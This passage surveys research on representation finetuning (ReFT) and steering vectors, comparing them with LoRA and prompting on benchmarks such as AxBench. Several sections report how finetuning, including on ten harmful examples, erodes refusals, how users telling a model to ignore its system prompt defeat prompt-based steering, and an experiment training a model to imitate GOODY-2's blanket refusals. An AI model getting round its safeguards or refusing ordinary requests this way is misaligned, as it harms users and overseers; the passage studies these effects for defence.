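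Merging LoRA matrices into the model's weights is impractical when one server handles many users who each have their own finetuned version. The server processes many tokens at once while reading prompts, and its speed depends mostly on how fast it can calculate. When it writes answers, it produces one token at a time for each user and spends much of its time fetching data from memory. Separate LoRA matrices for each user add to that data. Edits that apply only to the prompt add nothing to fetch while the server writes answers.

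With 512 finetuned versions of Llama 3.1 70B, Lanpouthakoun and colleagues found that prompt-only DiReFT produced 1.9 times as many tokens per second as ordinary LoRA. Prompt-only LoRA was almost as fast, at 1.87 times, so most of the gain on this model came from skipping the generated tokens, which either method can do. DiReFT had a larger advantage on the 8B model, where it reached 2.21 times the speed of ordinary LoRA and prompt-only LoRA reached 1.83 times.

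They say restricting the methods to the prompt made no significant difference to benchmark accuracy, but their table marks nine of its 16 comparisons as statistically significant. In eight of those nine, accuracy was higher when the method was applied to every token. On the 8B model, rank-16 DiReFT scored 49.3 when applied only to the prompt, 3.4 points lower than when applied to every token.

### How has ReFT done in later tests?

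In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) compared LoRA and ReFT on four newer models and 11 tasks, including translation, step-by-step arithmetic and refusing toxic requests. They trained on ten examples per task and tested on 50 prompts that did not state the task. For ReFT, they used DiReFT, applied to every token at every layer. They limited LoRA to one weight matrix per layer. The table gives average accuracy on ten of the tasks.

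| Method | Rank | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFT | 1 | 65.1 | 76.8 | 73.7 | 84.9 |
| ReFT | 4 | 55.6 | 80.8 | 72.1 | 67.0 |
| ReFT | 8 | 56.8 | 80.1 | 73.1 | 64.2 |
| LoRA | 1 | 62.4 | 78.8 | 82.9 | 77.9 |
| LoRA | 4 | 67.9 | 84.2 | 76.4 | 81.6 |
| LoRA | 8 | 63.4 | 79.0 | 83.3 | 76.3 |

Neither ReFT nor LoRA leads reliably. At rank 1, each scores higher on two of the four models, and their averages are almost equal (75.1 for ReFT and 75.5 for LoRA). At ranks 4 and 8, LoRA leads by about 9 and 7 points. ReFT's drop at these ranks may be partly due to tuning, because both ranks used the same learning rate and DiReFT without rescaling needs a different one at each rank. Over all 11 tasks at rank 1, LoRA averaged higher with 100 examples (85.0 to ReFT's 82.3), but ReFT averaged higher with 450 (82.4 to LoRA's 81.2).

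CLAS, the method Hsu and colleagues propose, outperformed both on three of the four models when given ten examples. It takes a fixed direction from a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a concept in hidden representations, and learns only how strongly to add that direction at each token. Mathematically, CLAS is a rank-1 DiReFT with a fixed output direction. Its lead mostly disappeared with 100 examples, which suggests that a good fixed direction helps mainly when there is too little data to learn one. A plain prompt stating the task was also hard to beat. On Qwen2.5-7B, it averaged 86.8 over the ten tasks, compared with 86.3 for CLAS and 76.8 for rank-1 ReFT.

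They also measured how training for one task affects performance on the others, by testing each trained model on all 11 tasks with prompts that did state the task. Averaged over the four models, training for GSM8K at rank 1 lowered accuracy by 6.9 points with ReFT and 3.0 with LoRA. Training to refuse toxic requests lowered it by 27.3 points with ReFT and 19.6 with LoRA. The 70B model, for example, lost 92 points on GSM8K after ReFT trained it to refuse. At rank 8, refusal training lowered accuracy by an average of 12.9 points with ReFT and 15.0 with LoRA. Training models to comply with harmful requests lowered accuracy by over 50 points with either method and failed even to make them comply. Freezing the weights evidently does not protect a model's other abilities while the edits are active.

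The study also gives evidence on whether the directions that ReFT learns represent concepts. Hsu and colleagues tried to detect each task's concept from the position of h along a single direction. Averaged over layers, accuracy was 93% to 97% for the probe directions, 68% to 74% for ReFT's directions, and 66% to 68% for random ones. When the steering strength depended on h, random directions could steer the models about as well as the probe directions on six of the 11 tasks. This supports the suspicion that a trained edit can work along a direction with no particular meaning.

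In *HEFT*, Hill (2025) finetuned Llama-2 7B with LoRA, merged the result into the weights and then trained a LoReFT edit on top. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, three epochs of LoRA followed by three of LoReFT gave 85.17% accuracy, compared with 85.05% for 20 epochs of LoRA alone and 83.36% for 20 epochs of LoReFT alone. The first two scores differ by about four questions out of 3,270. Hill also didn't test three epochs of LoRA alone, so LoReFT may have added nothing.

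LoReFT edited one token at one layer with a rank-4 intervention, which has 32,772 parameters, and scored within 1.7 points of LoRA. It trained in 2 hours 19 minutes, compared with 6 hours 52 minutes for LoRA. But Hill's published code pads every LoRA example to 2,048 tokens and processes these examples one at a time, while it processes LoReFT examples in batches of eight. The code also trains LoRA to predict the passage and question as well as the answer. The training times are therefore weak evidence about which method is inherently faster.

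*Representation Finetuning for Continual Learning* (Luo, Ran and colleagues, 2026) applied the LoReFT formula to image classifiers that must learn a series of tasks without forgetting earlier ones. Its method, CoRe, beat three other PEFT methods on most datasets, usually by less than two points. For example, when new classes of CIFAR images arrived five at a time, CoRe averaged 91.3%, against 90.7% for the best alternative. The gains were larger when the task was to tell aircraft models apart (75.1% against 69.3%) and when some classes had very few examples (89.4% against 87.0%).

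The CoRe paper does not compare CoRe with LoRA. It also trains the edits only on the first task, then freezes them and updates just the classifier for later tasks. Because the rest of the network stayed fixed, it could hardly forget what it had learned, so the results mainly show that LoReFT can adapt an image model well once, not that it can keep learning.

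## How useful is ReFT for steering and controlling a model?

Steering a model means changing how it behaves while it runs, for example by making it keep to a topic or refuse certain requests. Most people do this with a prompt. Anyone with access to the model's hidden representations can instead add a steering vector to them, which researchers were already doing before ReFT.

Activation addition makes a steering vector from two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". One runs the model on both, takes a hidden representation from each at the same layer, and subtracts the second from the first. Adding the difference to every token at that layer pushes the model towards the first prompt. An appendix to *ReFT* writes this as:

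a = h(x⁺) − h(x⁻)

Φ(h) = h + c·a

The number c sets the strength. The method needs no training, and every token gets the same push.

LoReFT includes activation addition, which changes h to h + c·a, as a special case. If R is the vector a scaled to length 1, W equals R, and b is c times the length of a, then Wh and Rh cancel, leaving h + c·a. Normally LoReFT learns a W that differs from R, so its edit depends on h. Suppose two tokens have values of 1 and 6 along some direction. Using activation addition to add 4 takes them to 5 and 10. LoReFT could instead take both to 5, or raise the first to 5 and leave the second at 6.

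### Could interventions align a model?

Developers usually align a model, or train it to behave as they intend, by finetuning it on good answers and often on human preferences. In *What is representation finetuning?*, the researchers behind ReFT hope to show that training interventions can also align a model. They argue that this produces "a grey-box model that you have partial control over", because you know how the model will behave under a given intervention, and that more causal abstraction gives you more control.

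The instruction-following results support the claim about steering to some extent, since LoReFT turned a base model into a decent chatbot. The evidence for control is weaker. Unlike DAS, LoReFT does not test whether an edit has a predicted effect, so users find out what the edit does on new inputs by trying them, as with any finetuned model.

*ReFT* also demonstrates control in two small experiments, with sample answers but no scores. In the first, the researchers made Llama-2-Chat imitate GOODY-2, a parody chatbot that refuses almost every question on ethical grounds. They used a rank-4 edit with 32,772 parameters, applied to the last prompt token at layer 15. They trained it on GOODY-2's answers to five prompts, including "What's 2+2?" and one that told the model to forget its instructions. Training took less than 30 seconds on one GPU. When asked whether people find poodles or doodles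 cuter, the edited model warned against swaying opinions and said it was a matter of personal preference. But the original Llama-2-Chat had not picked a breed either, so this example shows a change of style more than a new behaviour.

The second experiment combined two skills. The researchers divided a rank-8 edit of LLaMA-7B into two halves of four dimensions each. They trained one half on 1,000 English sentence openings with German endings, and the other on 1,000 examples of following instructions in English. With both halves switched on, the model answered English questions in German. When asked how to reduce air pollution, it listed suggestions in slightly faulty German. With only the German half on, it had produced just a fragment about the air being made clean.

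The rows of R are orthogonal, so neither half can overwrite the other's values at the layer where they act. Their effects can still interfere in later layers, so orthogonality does not guarantee that two edits will combine well. In the only other sample, about stopping a Linux process, the German half alone already gave a short answer in German. Two samples are too few to tell how often the combination works.

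### AxBench: steering against prompting

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested steering on a much larger scale and compared it with prompting. They used two layers in each of the chat versions of Gemma-2 2B and 9B, and for each layer drew 500 concepts from a list of features found by sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a second network that learns, without labels, to rebuild each hidden representation from a few of many thousands of directions. Another AI model then describes what each direction seems to represent.

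Each concept came with 144 training examples, half of which contained it. To test steering, Wu and colleagues gave the model ten everyday instructions per concept. An AI judge rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a low rating on any of them reduces it heavily. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and any rating of 0 makes the score 0. For the steering vectors, they tried 14 strengths, chose the best on half the instructions and scored it on the other half. They made no such adjustment for prompting or finetuning, so the comparison slightly favours the steering vectors.

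They also introduced ReFT-r1, which learns a single direction, w, for both detecting and steering a concept. A token's detection score is h·w, or zero if that is negative. During training, the method averages the k highest scores in a text and adds w multiplied by that average to every token's representation. If k is 2 and the highest scores are 6 and 4, it adds 5w. The loss favours correct prediction of the example text and penalises detection scores outside the top k, so that only a few tokens score highly. After training, steering the model means adding w at a chosen strength. Despite its name, ReFT-r1 therefore produces an ordinary steering vector, which doesn't depend on h as LoReFT's edit does.

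The table gives the steering scores. Its last column gives the probability that a method ranks a text with the concept above a text without it. Random guessing would give 0.5.

| Method | Average | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 | – |
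| Full finetuning | 0.676 | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.942 |
| SAE | 0.165 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.940 |

Prompting scored highest, followed by finetuning. LoReFT, which Wu and colleagues count as finetuning, beat LoRA at all four layers and matched prompting on the 2B model. They ran full finetuning on only 20 concepts, and only on the 2B model. ReFT-r1 was competitive on the 2B model, especially at layer 10, but at layer 31 of the 9B model its score was well under half that of prompting.

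The SAEs did badly even though the concepts came from their own feature lists. Wu and colleagues partly blame poor feature descriptions, which often fit individual words better than broader ideas. A later study chose the SAE features more carefully and scored 0.546 at layer 20 of the 9B model, a result Bao and colleagues include in their comparison. That is not far below ReFT-r1's 0.630, so much of the original gap seems to come from the choice of features.

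The linear probe detected concepts about as well as any method, yet it steered worse than the SAEs. This matters for using interpretability to control models, because knowing which direction reveals a concept evidently does not tell you how to produce it. Probe directions did steer well in CLAS, which adjusts the steering for each token.

### Better training for steering

The methods that did well on AxBench learned to imitate example answers. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, suspected that this was the wrong objective for chat models, whose developers had already trained them on preferences between answers. Their alternative, RePS, uses pairs of answers to the same instruction x, one ordinary (y) and one containing the concept (yᶜ). With the steering vector switched on, training tries to increase:

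Δ⁺ = (β/|yᶜ|) log p(yᶜ | x) − (1/|y|) log p(y | x)

Here |y| is the answer's length in tokens, so Δ⁺ compares average log-probabilities per token. The weight β is at least 1 and grows when the unedited model assigns the concept answer a low probability. A second term removes any positive component of h along the vector and trains the model to prefer the ordinary answer, so one vector is trained both to add a concept and to suppress it. The researchers also varied the vector's strength at random during training, which made training more stable.

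The next table compares imitation with RePS, averaging results over the two layers tested in each Gemma-2 model. LoRA and LoReFT had rank 4 and acted at four layers.

| Method | Training | Gemma-2 2B | Gemma-2 9B | Gemma-3 12B | Gemma-3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | – | 0.71 | 1.07 | 1.49 | 1.55 |
| Steering vector | Imitation | 0.62 | 0.68 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| Steering vector | RePS | 0.68 | 0.76 | 1.23 | 1.27 |
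| LoRA | Imitation | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| LoRA | RePS | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| LoReFT | Imitation | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| LoReFT | RePS | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.44 |

The Gemma-3 tests used fewer concepts and allowed longer answers, so their scores are not comparable with the Gemma-2 ones. Still, the methods rank very differently from one model to another. LoReFT beat prompting on the smallest model but did far worse than a plain steering vector on the largest, where the researchers describe it as "failing almost catastrophically". They suggest that a more thorough search for settings might help, although they had already tried 168 combinations for each method on the larger models. LoReFT did better at arithmetic on the 13B model than on the 7B one, but given these results, that improvement may not continue at larger sizes or carry over to steering.

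Wu, Yu and colleagues also used the steering vectors in reverse, to keep a concept out of the model's answers. In ordinary use, prompting the model to avoid the concept worked better, scoring 1.26 on the 27B model against 1.03 for RePS. RePS did better when users told the model to ignore its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. In a test with 20 simple rules, the RePS vector scored 0.73 on the 27B model and the prompt scored 0.28. Larger models were easier to attack with such requests, presumably because they follow the user's instructions better.

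This result is the best argument for steering in these experiments, because a user's prompt cannot remove an edit to the model's hidden representations. But the researchers tested suppression only with steering vectors, so the result does not show that LoReFT would be equally robust.

### Steering only the prompt

Bao and colleagues borrowed ReFT's idea of editing only a few prompt tokens and applied it to steering vectors. They also trained each vector's strength together with its direction, so they didn't have to search for a good strength for every concept. On AxBench, their prompt-only vectors scored 0.803 on Gemma-2 2B and 0.905 on Gemma-2 9B when trained on preferences. They list LoReFT at 0.701 and 0.777, copied from the original AxBench results.

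Part of this lead comes from the training objective. When trained by imitation, as LoReFT was, the prompt-only vectors scored 0.758 on the 2B model and 0.859 on the 9B model. Wu, Yu and colleagues had obtained a slightly higher score of 0.768 on the 2B model with an imitation-trained LoReFT at the same layer. The advantage over LoReFT is therefore clear only on the 9B model. Even so, the fixed vector performs well enough to suggest that steering towards a single concept seldom needs an edit that depends on the input.

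On Qwen2.5-32B, the preference-trained vector applied only to the prompt scored 1.102, compared with 1.060 for prompting. Prompt-only editing alone is therefore unlikely to explain LoReFT's poor results on Gemma-3 27B.

The prompt-only vectors also reduced accuracy less when Bao and colleagues steered models towards unrelated concepts during school math problems. Qwen2.5-32B normally got 97% right. It got 6.6% with an imitation-trained vector on every token, 78.2% with a prompt-only vector, and 93.4% with a steering prompt. Across the three models, vectors on every token lowered accuracy by 68 to 90 percentage points and prompt-only vectors by 18 to 29, which is still a large loss for an edit that only has to bring up a topic.

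When the user's instructions told the model to avoid the concept, preference-trained vectors applied to every token kept it in the answer most reliably, while steering prompts were the easiest to override. Vectors applied only to the prompt were in between, but they preserved more of the model's other abilities for a given level of resistance to these instructions. Their effect weakened on the two Gemma models when the prompt was about 1,000 tokens long.

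### Protecting refusals during finetuning

Finetuning can weaken a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, even when the training data are harmless. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, try to prevent this by restricting where a LoReFT edit can act. At each edited layer of the original model, they find a small set of directions that mediate refusals and collect them in a matrix, B. They then add a penalty to the training loss:

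loss = task loss + λ‖BBᵀ(Φ(h) − h)‖²

Multiplying by BBᵀ keeps only the part of the edit along the refusal directions. If the first coordinate were the only refusal direction, an edit of [2, 3, 0] would have a penalty of 4λ and an edit of [0, 3, 2] would have none. Training on the task can therefore still change the representation outside the refusal directions without penalty.

The most useful experiment for judging ReFT varies λ on Llama-3.1 8B. Before finetuning, 7% of harmful requests succeeded. Plain ReFT, with λ at zero, raised this to 41%, so freezing the weights did not preserve the model's refusals. With λ at 0.1, 12% succeeded, and the model's score on useful tasks fell only from 0.781 to 0.772. With λ at 0.5, the success rate was 7%, the same as before finetuning, but the useful-task score dropped to 0.749.

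After finetuning on math problems, 34% to 39% of attacks succeeded against the LoRA version, depending on the test set, compared with 3.5% to 5% against the RefusalGuard version. Math accuracy was 81.0% with LoRA and 79.3% with RefusalGuard. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri also finetuned the model on ten harmful examples. Attacks then succeeded 69% to 75% of the time with LoRA and 0.9% to 2% with RefusalGuard. Oddly, fewer attacks succeeded against RefusalGuard after harmful training than after math training, so the general pattern is more believable than the exact figures.

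The penalty applies only at the edited layers, so later layers could still turn a permitted edit into a change along the refusal directions. Whoever runs the training also chooses λ, so an attacker would leave the penalty out. RefusalGuard could still help a company that finetunes its own model or trains models on customers' data.

### What would control require?

In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) propose judging steering by the same criteria as finetuning and prompting, including reliability, specificity (changing one behaviour without harming others) and reversibility. They rate trained steering methods well on all three.

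Reversibility is the easiest to accept, because removing an edit restores the original model. This is no advantage over LoRA, though, which is just as easy to remove if it hasn't been merged into the weights. The good rating for specificity is hard to reconcile with the math results of Bao and colleagues, or with the large losses on other tasks after refusal training in the contextual steering study.

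How reliably a model can be steered depends on what one wants to control. AxBench mostly measures whether a model includes a given topic in its answer, and on the larger Gemma models a well-written prompt still achieves this better than any edit. Honesty and harmlessness are harder to define and judge than the mention of a topic, so a method could do well on AxBench and still fail to make a model honest in situations its developers never tested.

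Steering a model with ReFT also requires access to its hidden representations. A company that runs its own model has this access, as does anyone who downloads an open-weight model. Customers who use a model only through a chat window or an ordinary programming interface do not, so they must rely on prompts. An edit can withstand hostile text from users, but someone who has the weights can switch it off or train another edit against it.

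People with bad aims can use these methods as easily as anyone else. *ReFT* presents the GOODY-2 experiment as a way to make a chat model safer, but the method is not limited to that use. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that people could use their vectors to make models harmful, deceptive or biased. Such edits can fail, as they did when Hsu and colleagues tried to train compliance. But Asif and Mohammadi Amiri found that both LoRA and ordinary ReFT quickly eroded refusals with only ten harmful examples. Developers who release a model's weights therefore cannot rely on it to keep refusing harmful requests.
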